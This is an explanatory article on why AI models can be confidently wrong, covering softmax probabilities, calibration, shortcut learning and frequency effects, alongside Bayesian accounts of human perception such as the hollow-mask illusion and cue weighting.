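# Statistical inference and perception in AI systems, and why models can be confidently wrong

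## Background: predictions, probabilities and confidence

Image classifiers, chatbots and programs that read medical scans are all statistical models. Engineers build them from examples, each an input paired with its right answer, rather than by writing rules for telling, say, a cat from a dog. A training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs fit the examples. A textbook classifier for small pictures of clothing has fewer than 8,000 parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. The trained model then produces answers for inputs that were not among the examples. Most of these answers may be right, but some are wrong, and the wrong ones often look just as certain as the right ones. The explanation starts with the fact that the model computes a probability for each possible answer.

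### From scores to probabilities

The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* uses the example of a model that sorts product photos for a clothing shop. In a simplified version with only two possible answers, shirt and T-shirt, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each answer for every photo. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. For example, a photo might get 2.0 for shirt and 0.6 for T-shirt.

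A function called softmax turns these logits into probabilities. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Here $e^{2.0}$ is 7.39 and $e^{0.6}$ is 1.82, which add up to 9.21, so shirt gets 7.39/9.21, or 80%, and T-shirt gets the other 20%. The probability of an answer given the input is usually written $p(\text{answer} \mid \text{input})$. Only the gap between the logits matters, so 12.0 and 10.6 would also give 80% and 20%. The probabilities of the listed answers always add up to one, whatever the photo shows.

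### What training pushes towards

Before training, these probabilities are arbitrary. Training improves them by means of a loss, a number that measures how badly the model did on an example. The standard choice is cross-entropy:

$$\text{loss} = -\log p(\text{correct answer} \mid \text{input})$$

The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce the largest losses. If the photo above shows a shirt, the loss is 0.22. If it shows a T-shirt, the loss is 1.62, and it would have been 4.6 if the model had given T-shirt a probability of only 1%.

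After each example, training shifts the logits slightly, in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and what the example showed. Suppose a model cannot tell apart 100 blurry photos, 60 of shirts and 40 of T-shirts, and currently gives "shirt" a probability of 80% for all of them. Each shirt photo pushes the shirt logit up by 0.2 units, for a total of 12, and each T-shirt photo pushes it down by 0.8, for a total of 32, so the probability falls. At 60%, the upward and downward pushes total 24 units each, and the probability stops changing.

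So the model ends up predicting the frequency in its examples. Its average loss over the hundred photos is then 0.67, compared with 0.98 for a model that gives "shirt" a probability of 90%. Statisticians call a loss strictly proper if a forecaster can minimize its expected value only by reporting the true probability. *Generative Cross-Entropy* (2026) describes cross-entropy as the canonical example.

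These frequencies are those of the training distribution, which is the mix of cases the examples were drawn from, including the proportion of each. If another shop sells mostly T-shirts, the procedure has not accounted for that.

Even within the training distribution, cross-entropy favours accurate probabilities but does not ensure them, because the guarantee holds for unlimited data and real datasets are finite. A large enough model could memorise each of the hundred blurry photos by an incidental detail, such as a speck, and label every one correctly. *Softmax Regression* shows that multiplying all the logits by a constant greater than 1 would then keep lowering the loss, pushing the probabilities towards 0 and 100% without changing any answer. The next blurry photo may then get 99% as well. How much this matters in practice has varied. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*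 (2023) reports that small early networks gave reliable probabilities, the larger image classifiers of around 2017 gave poor ones, and the newest networks of 2023 did surprisingly well again, although all were typically trained on losses of this kind.

### Language models and vision-language models

A language model works the same way, but its input is a stretch of text and its possible answers are all the tokens (words or pieces of words) that might come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example "so long and thanks for", after which a model might put 44% on "all", 33% on "the", 15% on "your" and 8% on "that". To write, the program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. It answers questions in the same way. After "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" the most probable continuation begins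 with "Charles", and after "Charles" comes "Darwin", because the training text contains many questions followed by their answers.

Developers build these models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web, with cross-entropy as the loss. The resulting base model approximates the distribution of its training text. There is good evidence that the probabilities it gives its answers also roughly match how often those answers are right. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why this should be expected. Suppose that when a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 70%, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the favourite's probability whenever it is 70% would reduce the loss, and long training should already have made such a simple change.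 The argument assumes that the model can predict its answer before writing it. Where that is hard, as when the model first reasons at length, Nakkiran and colleagues expected the probabilities to stop matching the model's accuracy, and in their experiments they did.

Developers then post-train the base model. They first train it on instructions paired with good responses, still using cross-entropy, and then switch to rewards. In preference training, people or other models compare two responses, and the procedure makes the preferred one more probable. The preferred response can be false. For example, Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a pair in which the chosen answer falsely claims that Americans call all processed, bottled foods smoothies. On mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, developers reward correct responses.

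Training on rewards changes a model's probabilities differently from training on cross-entropy. Suppose a model labels the blurry photos by answering at random according to its probabilities, and earns one point for each right answer. At 60% shirt and 40% T-shirt, it averages 0.52 points. If it always answers shirt, it averages 0.60. The reward is highest when all the probability is on the most likely answer, so the output no longer shows the 40% chance of being wrong. Developers limit this effect with a penalty for moving too far from the base model, which is why *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes post-training as redistributing probability within what pretraining has already learned.

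*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints plots that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published for its model GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the pretrained model's probabilities matched its share of right answers well, but they matched less well after reinforcement learning. It is less clear which part of post-training causes this decline. Nakkiran and colleagues point to instruction tuning with reinforcement learning, whereas an earlier analysis by Zhu and colleagues, summarised in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), points to instruction tuning itself and the use of synthetic training data.

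A vision-language model takes images as well as text and answers in text. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the design of LLaVA, an early open model. An image encoder converts the picture into lists of numbers, and a small network called a projector converts those into the format that the language model uses for tokens. The language model receives them before the question, as if they were words, and then generates its answer token by token, as a text-only model does.

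In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) connected an image encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a text-only language model with 743 billion, and trained only a 50-million-parameter projector between them. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of questions about images from many academic subjects, the combined system got 56.8% right. With the images removed it still got 42.3%, where random guessing would have given 12.2%. Some of that is legitimate, since the wording of a question can be enough to answer it. But it shows that the language model already assigns probabilities to possible answers before it receives an image. Lee and colleagues call the language model in this role "the prior", a term for what a person or a model expects before taking the present evidence into account. In most current vision-language models, the encoder and the language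 model are trained together, so the balance between the prior and the image may be different.

### Three senses of confidence

When people call a model confident they may mean any of three things, and a model can have one without the others.

The first is computed probability, the number that softmax outputs. For a one-word answer, it is easy to read off. For a longer answer, you have to multiply the probabilities of all the tokens, and the product alone is a poor measure of confidence in the answer. Ten tokens at 90% each give 35%, even if the only uncertainty was about phrasing. Different strings can also have the same meaning, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues address this by asking the model the same question many times, grouping the answers by meaning, and taking the largest group's share as the model's confidence.

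Stated confidence is how sure a language model says it is when asked, for instance "I am 80% sure". The model produces the "80" as a token like any other, and nothing in the architecture ties it to the probabilities behind the answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that a model's stated confidence can be reliable when its computed probabilities are poor, or the reverse. Some studies have found stated confidence more reliable after post-training has distorted the computed probabilities.

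Confidence can also refer to tone. A flat declarative sentence sounds certain, while a hedge or a refusal sounds doubtful, and most users have nothing else to go by. Kalai and colleagues asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Each reply, read alone, looks like a fact somebody has looked up. Three different dates, however, suggest that the computed probability was spread thinly over many days of the year. If so, the tone of the replies did not convey the uncertainty in the model's computation.

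### Calibration

Whether a stated confidence deserves trust depends on how often predictions made with that confidence come true, a question weather forecasters worked on long before language models existed. A forecaster is well calibrated if rain falls on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and likewise for every other figure. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, published by the statistician Dawid in 1982, uses essentially this definition. It applies directly to models, so 80% of the answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right. A single wrong answer at 80% is therefore no evidence of bad calibration, since one in five such answers should be wrong.

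Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that answers 100 questions, gets 90 right and reports 99% confidence in every answer is accurate but overconfident, and its confidence doesn't show which ten answers are wrong. A second model also gets 90 right, but it reports 98% confidence on fifty questions, of which it gets 49 right, and 82% on the other fifty, of which it gets 41 right. Checking only the second fifty would catch nine of its ten errors. A leaderboard that ranks by accuracy would show the two models as tied.

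Forecasts can also be well calibrated but useless. Dawid mentions a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day. The figure is correct on average but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Similarly, if a third model attached 90% to each of its hundred answers and ninety were right, it would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help anyone find the ten wrong answers. It would lack ranking ability, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, which researchers measure with separate scores.

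Calibration always refers to some set of cases. A forecaster who is well calibrated in Denver may be poorly calibrated in Mumbai, and the Denver record would not show it.

### What is missing when a model is sure and wrong?

When a base model gives its answers a probability of 70%, about 70% of them are right over many ordinary questions, presumably because the text people write mostly agrees with the world. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc, 2025) argues that a language model moves from token to token along learned probabilities, that nothing in the process distinguishes a true continuation from a false one, and that plausible wording takes the place of judgement. This is a largely fair description of the procedure, but it seems too strong as a claim about the results, because the probabilities would not match accuracy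 in this way if they had nothing to do with truth. The harder cases are those where the text disagrees with the world and the model's probability stays high anyway.

Dawid's forecaster learns the next day whether it rained and can use that in the next forecast, but a language model's parameters are fixed while it is in use. The model can respond to a correction within a conversation, but, as Jurafsky and Martin note, it loses whatever it picked up that way when the conversation ends. On most scientific accounts, human perception is also a form of inference and relies heavily on expectation, so inference alone doesn't distinguish models from people. A confident error could occur because the evidence is missing, because no step checks expectation against the evidence, or, as perhaps with the birthdays, only because doubt already present in the computation doesn't reach the person reading the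 answer.

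## How human perception combines expectation with evidence

The image on the retina isn't enough to determine what a person is looking at. A small ball nearby and a large one farther away can produce the same image, and no image includes an object's weight or temperature. In 1867 the physicist and physiologist Hermann von Helmholtz proposed that people perceive objects through unconscious inference, drawing conclusions from fragmentary signals and past experience so automatically that they notice only the result. *Knowledge in perception and illusion* (Gregory, 1997) compares perceptions to scientific hypotheses, which also go beyond the data and can be wrong.

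### Expectation as a prior

Researchers now usually express this idea with Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability that fixes how much a new signal should change an expectation:

$$p(\text{state} \mid \text{signal}) \propto p(\text{state}) \times p(\text{signal} \mid \text{state})$$

A state is one way the world might be, such as "this object is a bump". Its prior, $p(\text{state})$, is its probability before the signal is received. The likelihood, $p(\text{signal} \mid \text{state})$, is the probability of the signal if the world is in that state. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for every possible state, then scaling the products so that they add up to one, gives the posterior, which is the probability of each state given the signal.

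A grey disc on a screen that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom could look like a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Suppose a viewer assumes that light is nine times as likely to come from above as from below, and that bumps and dents are equally common. Multiplying the probabilities of each shape and its lighting gives 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for a bump and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for a dent, so the posterior probability of a bump is 90%. If the disc is turned upside down, the same calculation gives 90% for a dent.

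In *Efficient Visual Recalibration from Either Visual or Haptic Feedback*, Adams, Kerrigan and Graf (2010) fitted a model of this kind to people's judgements of shaded discs, and it accounted for about 92% of the variation. In their model, when the posterior probability that a disc is a bump is 90%, people call it a bump on about 90% of trials rather than every time, much as a language model picks a token according to its probabilities.

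### Weighting the senses

The theorem also covers the case where two senses provide estimates of the same quantity. Suppose a person looks at a ridge while touching it and wants to know its height. The estimates from each sense scatter around the true value, with a standard deviation σ. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and the person has no prior expectation about the height, the most probable height is a weighted average. The weight of each sense is proportional to one over its variance, σ²:

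$$\hat{s} = w_V\, s_V + w_T\, s_T, \qquad w_V = \frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2 + 1/\sigma_T^2}, \qquad w_T = 1 - w_V$$

If sight gives 50 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and touch gives 56 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the estimate is 51.2 mm. If blur raises the standard deviation for sight to 4 mm, the weights become 0.2 and 0.8 and the estimate moves to 54.8 mm. The combined estimate is also more precise than either sense alone, so even a fairly poor second sense helps a little. With the clear view, the combined standard deviation is 0.89 mm, compared with 1 mm for sight alone.

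A prior enters the formula as another estimate with its own variance. If the person only looks at the ridge but expects ridges to be about 60 mm high, with a standard deviation of 4 mm, the estimate is 50.6 mm with the clear view and 55 mm with the blurred view. On this account, a wrong expectation distorts the estimate little when the evidence is good, and more as the evidence gets worse. This depends on the person having a roughly correct sense of how good the evidence is.

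*Suboptimality in perceptual decision making* (Rahnev and Denison, 2018) describes a 2002 experiment by Marc Ernst and Martin Banks as a classic example of people following this rule. Four observers saw a horizontal bar in a mirror while force-feedback devices on the thumb and index finger simulated its edges. They compared two bars and reported which was taller. Ernst and Banks first measured each sense alone. By touch, observers could reliably tell bars apart when the heights differed by about 8.5%. By sight, they needed a difference of only 4% when the image was clear, but 20% when it was noisiest. According to the formula, they should have given sight a weight of about 82% with the clear image and 15% with the noisiest one.

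Ernst and Banks then had observers see and feel a bar at the same time, and secretly made its seen and felt heights differ by up to 6 mm. They used the height that observers judged equal to this bar to work out how much weight observers gave each sense, and the weights were close to the predictions. None of the four observers noticed the conflict. The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, so observers must have adjusted the weights within each one-second presentation.

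A match with the weighted-average rule can be weak evidence for it, because simpler strategies sometimes produce nearly the same behaviour. In *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, Allen and Goldreich (2026) compared the rule with using only the best cue and with taking a plain average. Their 34 participants held coin-like discs by the edge, without seeing them, and judged which of two was larger. They had two cues to size, the distance between their fingers and the dent the edge made in each fingertip. With round discs, the weighted average best described 16 of 23 people. But when Allen and Goldreich simulated 1,000 people who used only the best cue, a test of this type classified 516 of them as using the weighted average. They then made discs that weren't round, so that the two cues indicated different sizes. This design misclassified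 only 157 of the 1,000 simulated people, and the weighted average best described 10 of the 11 real people tested with it.

Averaging only makes sense if both signals come from the same object. Kayser and Shams (2015), in *Multisensory Causal Inference in the Brain*, describe what happens when a flash and a burst of noise come from different places. If the places are close together, people usually perceive one event and combine the two locations. If they are far apart, people keep them separate. At intermediate distances, each perceived location shifts part of the way towards the other, as if people were averaging the estimates for one event and for two. In the ridge example with the clear view, someone who thought it equally likely that they were seeing and touching the same ridge or different ones would put the felt height at 53.6 mm, halfway between 51.2 mm (same ridge) and 56 mm (different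 ridges). The inference goes wrong at a ventriloquist's show, where the audience hears the voice coming from the puppet.

### When expectation produces the error

The inside of a hollow mask, seen from a few metres away, looks like an ordinary protruding face. Gregory attributes this to knowledge of faces, which are almost never hollow. This expectation overrides the shading and the difference between the two eyes' images, which clearly indicates a hollow. The illusion is weaker when the mask is upside down, and it persists even when viewers know the mask is hollow. Gregory concludes that the knowledge used in perception is largely separate from what people consciously believe. He thinks this separation has advantages, because perception has to work in a fraction of a second and people whose beliefs determined what they saw would be blind to anything unusual.

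Evidence can still override expectation. A viewer who walks towards the mask sees it turn hollow at a distance of about a metre, and sees the face again after stepping back. This fits the weighting rule, since the difference between the two eyes' images grows as the object gets closer. The illusion may not affect everything a person does. Goodale, in *Fast Actions are Resistent to the Hollow-face Illusion*, reports that rapid movements towards a target resist the illusion even while the person sees a protruding face.

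Experience can also change some expectations. *Experience can change the 'light-from-above' prior* (Adams, Graf and Ernst, 2004) and a conference abstract, *Re-learning the light source prior*, showed this by training people with touch. Observers first judged shaded discs with one eye, and their answers revealed where each of them assumed the light to be, which was roughly overhead. During training they could also feel the discs, whose bumps and dents were consistent with a light 30 degrees away from the assumed position. When they judged by sight alone again, their assumed light had moved slightly in the trained direction. The change carried over to a different task, judging how light or dark a surface was.

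In their 2010 experiments, Adams and colleagues tested which kind of feedback works best. One group looked at the discs with one eye and then touched them, and had to revise their first impression whenever touch contradicted it. The light direction they assumed shifted within hours. Another group received the same touch feedback but also saw the discs with both eyes from the start of each training trial, which made the true shape visible immediately. They learned much less, despite having more information. A further group touched nothing and saw the discs with both eyes only at the moments when the first group would have been touching one. They learned as much as the first group. People adjust an expectation most readily when it has just given them a wrong impression that they then had to correct, which Adams and colleagues call the "oops" factor. Some of the change was still measurable days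 later, although the observers had presumably spent most of the time between sessions under overhead light.

It is less clear how far such retraining reaches. *Modification of the convexity prior but not the light-from-above prior*, a study that used similar training, found that the assumed light changed when people judged shapes but not when they searched for an odd disc among others. Meng and Zaidi (2011), in *Visual Effects of Haptic Feedback Are Large but Local*, found that touch had large but temporary effects. They suspect that their observers briefly gave more weight to touch rather than changing their underlying assumptions. People may also have more than one light prior. *Distinct processes of lighting priors for lightness and 3-D shape perception* (2021) reports that people assume light from the upper left when judging shape but from almost directly overhead when judging lightness,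 and that a person's bias in one task doesn't predict their bias in the other. This is hard to reconcile with the transfer between the two tasks found in 2004.

### What surrounds the inference

A viewer who approaches the hollow mask corrects the illusion by moving. Everyday perception offers many such opportunities because new signals arrive all the time, and a mistaken impression can last only if it fits them. Gregory suggests that these signals keep people from confusing the present with the past, even though so much of what they perceive comes from stored knowledge.

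People also choose which evidence to gather. Cassey, Evens and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Sampling of Information in Perceptual Decision-Making*, calculated that someone with limited time should divide it between two sources in proportion to their noise, so a source twice as noisy as the other should get two thirds of the time. They asked people to compare the directions of two patterns of moving dots, each of which appeared only while the person looked at it. People spent longer on the noisier pattern, which requires some awareness of which evidence is poor. The extra time was related to how uncertain they were about that pattern's direction.

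Having several senses adds precision, and as Ernst (2006) points out, it also lets one sense substitute for another that is degraded or unavailable. In the dark, for example, people can still find the edge of a table by touch.

Some errors can't be detected when they happen, only later from their consequences. In *Trust in haptic assistance* (Gibo, Mugge and Abbink, 2017), ten people reached for a hidden target while holding a device that pushed them towards its supposed location. The push felt equally definite on every trial, but its direction was off by a random amount. A cluster of dots on a screen also indicated the target, precisely in some blocks of trials and vaguely in others. After each reach, the participants saw the true position and a score. From this feedback, much as Dawid's forecaster learns from the next day's weather, they learned to weight the push according to how wrong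 it had been. They were at least as accurate with both cues as with either one alone.

### Objections to the Bayesian account

The American psychologist James J. Gibson rejected the idea that perception is inference. In books published in 1950 and 1966, he argued that the light around an observer contains the necessary information, and that people pick it up directly, without relying on stored knowledge. He said they also directly perceive the significance that objects have for action, which he called affordances. Gregory objects that this doesn't explain how people recognise new kinds of object, such as telephones, and notes that Gibson generally denied that illusions occur.

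The shading experiments give Gibson's side some support. Adams and colleagues had observers judge the discs with one eye while biting on a moulded bar that kept their heads still. Expectation can affect perception most when a person can't move or use the other eye, so such studies may exaggerate its role in ordinary seeing. But people are still fooled by the hollow mask when they have both eyes open and are free to walk around, which is hard to explain if they simply pick up the information in the light.

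Rahnev and Denison raise a different objection. They use the Bayesian framework to define the best possible answer, then list many ways people fall short of it. For example, they reanalysed 68 sessions in which 17 people judged whether a striped pattern tilted clockwise or anticlockwise. In 57 sessions the person significantly favoured one answer, a kind of bias that can disappear in a group average. When one of two stimuli is more common, people lean towards it, but usually not enough, even if the experimenter tells them the odds before each trial.

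People also weight their senses less reliably than the classic experiment suggests. In one study, people locating things by sight and hearing treated sight as more reliable than it was, and in several others, people did no better with two cues than with one. Children don't combine their senses optimally until about age ten. Rahnev and Denison add that researchers may underreport such failures because they often expect optimal combination.

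These findings suggest that people can rely too much on some expectations and too little on others. An expectation about faces, built up over a lifetime, can override good evidence, while odds learned a few minutes ago tend to get too little weight. Perception can also shift away from what people expect. In the size-weight illusion, the smaller of two equally heavy objects feels heavier. Gregory attributes this to the knowledge that larger objects are usually heavier, but simply averaging that expectation with the evidence would make the larger one feel heavier.

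None of this shows that the Bayesian account is wrong, because people could be using the right strategy imprecisely. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* (2019) points out that several earlier studies could not distinguish imprecise calculation from a fundamentally wrong strategy. Rahnev and Denison want the field to stop asking whether people are optimal and instead model how they reach their decisions. *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (Yeon and Rahnev, 2020) is one such attempt. In four experiments where people chose among several possible answers, most of the information in the sensory representation was missing from the representation on which they based their decision, so useful evidence can fail to reach the answer in people too.

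### How well people know when they are right

An ideal Bayesian observer would report the posterior probability that its answer is correct as its confidence, and would be perfectly calibrated. In the studies that Rahnev and Denison review, however, people tend to be overconfident on hard perceptual tasks and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern, known as the hard-easy effect, also appears with general-knowledge questions. For instance, someone who is about 75% confident whatever the task would be overconfident on a task they get right 60% of the time and underconfident on one they get right 90% of the time.

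Confidence can also change independently of accuracy. People who have to answer quickly make more mistakes, but in some experiments they remain just as confident. When people choose between two answers, they usually weigh the evidence for each equally, but they tend to base their confidence mainly on the evidence for the answer they chose. Strengthening the evidence for both answers could therefore raise confidence without making the choice easier. People are also more likely to be highly confident in a judgement about a colour if they have just been highly confident in a judgement about a letter.

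Psychologists study ranking ability separately, under the name metacognitive sensitivity, a term that Rahnev and Denison credit to Fleming and Lau (2014). To measure it, Maniscalco and Lau estimated how well people could have told two stimuli apart using only the information reflected in their confidence ratings, then divided that by how well they actually did. An ideal observer would have a ratio of 1. Maniscalco and Lau found 0.77, so confidence reflected 23% less information than the choice itself. Some later studies found ratios close to 1, but many found values well below it. In at least one study the ratio was above 1, so people's confidence drew on information they had failed to use in their answers.

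One proposed reason for misplaced confidence is that people struggle to keep separate standards of evidence for different conditions. Rahnev and Denison describe experiments with faint and strong patterns in which observers seemed to apply a single compromise standard to both, even though they knew which patterns might appear where. Solovey and colleagues (2015) proposed that something similar happens between central and peripheral vision. This would make people too ready to report seeing things at the edge of the visual field, though such reports are only indirect evidence of how confident people feel. Suppose that when nothing is there, the internal signal varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1 at the centre of gaze and 2 at the edge. A person who reports an object whenever the signal exceeds 2 would then mistakenly report one about 2% of the time at the centre and 16% at the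 edge.

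## Why trained models favour the commonest patterns

People in the shading experiments revised an expectation when touch contradicted it. A trained model instead gets its expectations from training that lowers the average loss over all the examples, and a handful of exceptions can change that average only slightly.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

Suppose an animal classifier is trained on 500 photos of cows, 495 on grass and 5 on sand, and 500 photos of camels, 495 on sand and 5 on grass. A model that uses only the ground, answering "cow" for grass and "camel" for sand, gets 990 of the 1,000 photos right. Training moves its confidence in each answer towards how often that answer is right in the examples, so it ends up 99% confident in every answer. It is well calibrated on these photos, since 99% of its answers are right, even though it has learned nothing about either animal.

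Given a photo of a cow on a beach, this model answers "camel" with 99% confidence. A well-calibrated model can make one such mistake. But if somebody uses the model on a coast where cows and camels are equally common on the sand, only half its answers will be right, while its confidence will stay at 99% because the sand looks the same. This is an example of a distribution shift, which is a difference between a model's training distribution and the cases it handles in use.

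Training favours such a rule because it greatly reduces the average loss. A model that always gave each animal a 50% probability would have an average loss of 0.69, while the ground rule has one of 0.056. Most of that comes from the ten exceptions, which have a loss of 4.6 each but add only 0.046 when averaged over a thousand photos. A rule based on the animal's shape that is right 97% of the time on any ground has an average loss of 0.13, so it scores worse than the ground rule on these photos, although it would be far more useful on the coast.

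A model that uses both cues does better than one that uses either alone, but it may still misclassify a cow on a beach. Among the training photos taken on sand, the shape cue indicates a cow in about 20, of which 5 show cows and 15 show camels that the cue misidentified. Even a model that combined the two cues perfectly would therefore call a cow on sand a camel with 75% confidence, which is the correct probability for its training distribution.

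### Shortcuts

The ground is an example of a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but is not what the task is about. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) collected many failures caused by shortcuts in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. The cow on the beach is a real case, and one network labelled a green hillside with no animals on it as a herd of grazing sheep. Another network detected pneumonia well in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

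Geirhos and colleagues also trained a simple network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but when the shapes appeared in other positions, it did no better than guessing. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network had no way to determine from the pictures which rule the experimenters intended. A convolutional network would have avoided this shortcut because its design prevents it from relying on position.

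The usual way of testing a model doesn't expose shortcuts. Engineers set aside a random part of their data for the test, so the test photos show cows on grass in the same proportion as the training photos. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help much either, because cows mostly stand on grass.

Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to tell colours apart in a maze, which was surprising given their poor colour vision. The experimenters then found that the rats were smelling the paint. People also use context, since they recognise an object faster in its usual surroundings, but they depend on it much less than these networks did.

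### Why training settles on the easy feature

A network may not use a shortcut that exists in its data, because which features it learns also depends on its architecture, on the loss, and on gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts its parameters a little at a time. Gradient descent tends to find simple rules before complicated ones, which is known as simplicity bias. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates this with a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks the best move in each position. A network could get every position in the book right by learning chess or by learning to follow the arrows. It will typically learn to follow the arrows, which is no use in a new game.

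Learning the arrows would do little harm if the network also learned chess, but an early success removes most of the pressure to learn anything else. In the cow and camel example, a model that starts at 50% gets a push of 0.5 from every photo, or 500 in total, towards any feature that tells the animals apart. Once it has learned the ground rule, 990 photos push by only 0.01 each and the ten exceptions by 0.99 each, for a total of 19.8. The animals' shapes are still as informative, but the push towards learning them has fallen by 96%. A large network could also memorise the ten exceptions, leaving almost no push.

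Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018) named this effect gradient starvation in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. The gradient is the mathematical term for the push. They considered a class in which every example has feature A and one in ten also has feature B. Neither feature occurs outside the class, so either one alone is proof of the right answer. They proved that in a simplified network, the logit for B reaches at most a tenth of the logit for A. When the network is 99.99% confident about an example with only A, it is at most 72% confident about an example with only B.

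Researchers tested the idea by brightening every photo of a dog and darkening every photo of a cat. A standard network trained on these photos classified them, and new photos altered in the same way, with 100% accuracy. On unaltered photos, its accuracy was 43.2%, slightly worse than chance. The network had learned only the brightness, even though every training photo also showed whiskers and ears.

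The brightness cue was artificial and perfect, which makes this an extreme case. *Gradient Starvation* includes a more natural example, in which a network learned to tell blond from dark hair in 162,000 photos of celebrities. Only 1,387 of these, or 0.85%, showed blond men. The network was right on 94.6% of photos overall but on only 40.4% of the blond men. Adding a penalty for large logits, which stops the network from becoming so confident that the push disappears, raised accuracy on blond men to 83.2% and lowered overall accuracy to 91.6%. Ordinary training had therefore left unused much of the information in the photos that could help recognise blond men. This is good evidence that gradient starvation happens beyond the very simplified networks covered by the theory's proofs. However, the penalty needed careful tuning to this dataset, and in practice people often don't know which shortcut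 to look for.

### Frequency effects in text

Language models train mostly on text, in which some words, numbers and sentences are far more common than others. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) confirmed that Pythia-12B, an open model, completes a sequence of words more easily the more often that sequence occurs in its training data, as expected from training on next-token prediction. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) asked whether frequency also matters in tasks where it should be irrelevant, such as counting letters or decoding a cipher, where each question has one right answer.

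McCoy and colleagues expected language models to favour answers that are common in text. Their argument applies Bayes' theorem, with the answer in place of the state of the world and the question in place of the signal. The prior then depends on how common the answer is in text. If the model could do the task perfectly, every wrong answer would have a likelihood of zero and the prior would make no difference. But models are imperfect, so several answers keep some likelihood, and the prior affects which one the model gives. Suppose a list has 29 letters, and a model's slightly unreliable count gives a likelihood of 0.5 for 29 and 0.3 for 30. If 30 is four times as common in text as 29, multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives a ratio of 0.5 to 1.2, and the model answers 30 with a probability of 71%. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models should behave roughly as if they did this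 calculation, not that they actually do it.

GPT-4 was more accurate when the correct answer was common or probable in text. When it counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% of the time if the answer was 29. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) attributes this difference to 30 being the more common number in text. McCoy and colleagues also had GPT-4 put reversed sentences back in order. It succeeded with 97% of ordinary sentences and 53% of improbable strings of words. With a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, it decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable one. Its wrong answers tended to be more plausible than the correct ones. For example, it decoded a message about "Copyright Users" as one about "Prophetic Users", and an odd name, Annathon, as Annabeth.

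GPT-4 also did better on more common tasks. It was much better at the 13-place cipher, which people often use to hide spoilers on internet forums, than at a 2-place cipher, which is no harder but about 60 times rarer. It multiplied by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, more reliably than it multiplied by 7/5 and added 31. The frequency of the input had a weaker effect than the frequency of the answer.

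These results come from two models of June 2023, which answered directly without writing out any working. McCoy and colleagues were careful to say that rare answers are harder for such models, not that they are impossible, and that step-by-step prompting can raise accuracy a great deal. A milder effect is still present in more recent models. *The Shared Word* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.6 on Dutch puzzles whose answer is a word that fits several clues. Common words were easier to find, and the association between frequency and accuracy was 0.45 for the models and 0.34 for people. Since people show nearly the same effect on these puzzles, it is hardly a peculiarity of language models. (A fact that occurs only once in the training text is harder still, and raises problems of its own.)

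### Familiar puzzles with one detail changed

A more direct test is to take a question whose answer probably appeared many times in the model's training data and change a detail so that the answer is no longer correct. Researchers have done this with pictures, such as a dog given a fifth leg, and with riddles, logic puzzles and medical cases.

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The solution is that Friday is the name of his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", which leaves nothing to solve because three days after Friday is Monday. They made 30 such pairs and gave each riddle ten times to nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On average, the models got 84.9% of the real riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. A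 hundred people did better on the altered riddles, getting 80.5% of them right compared with 50.5% of the real ones.

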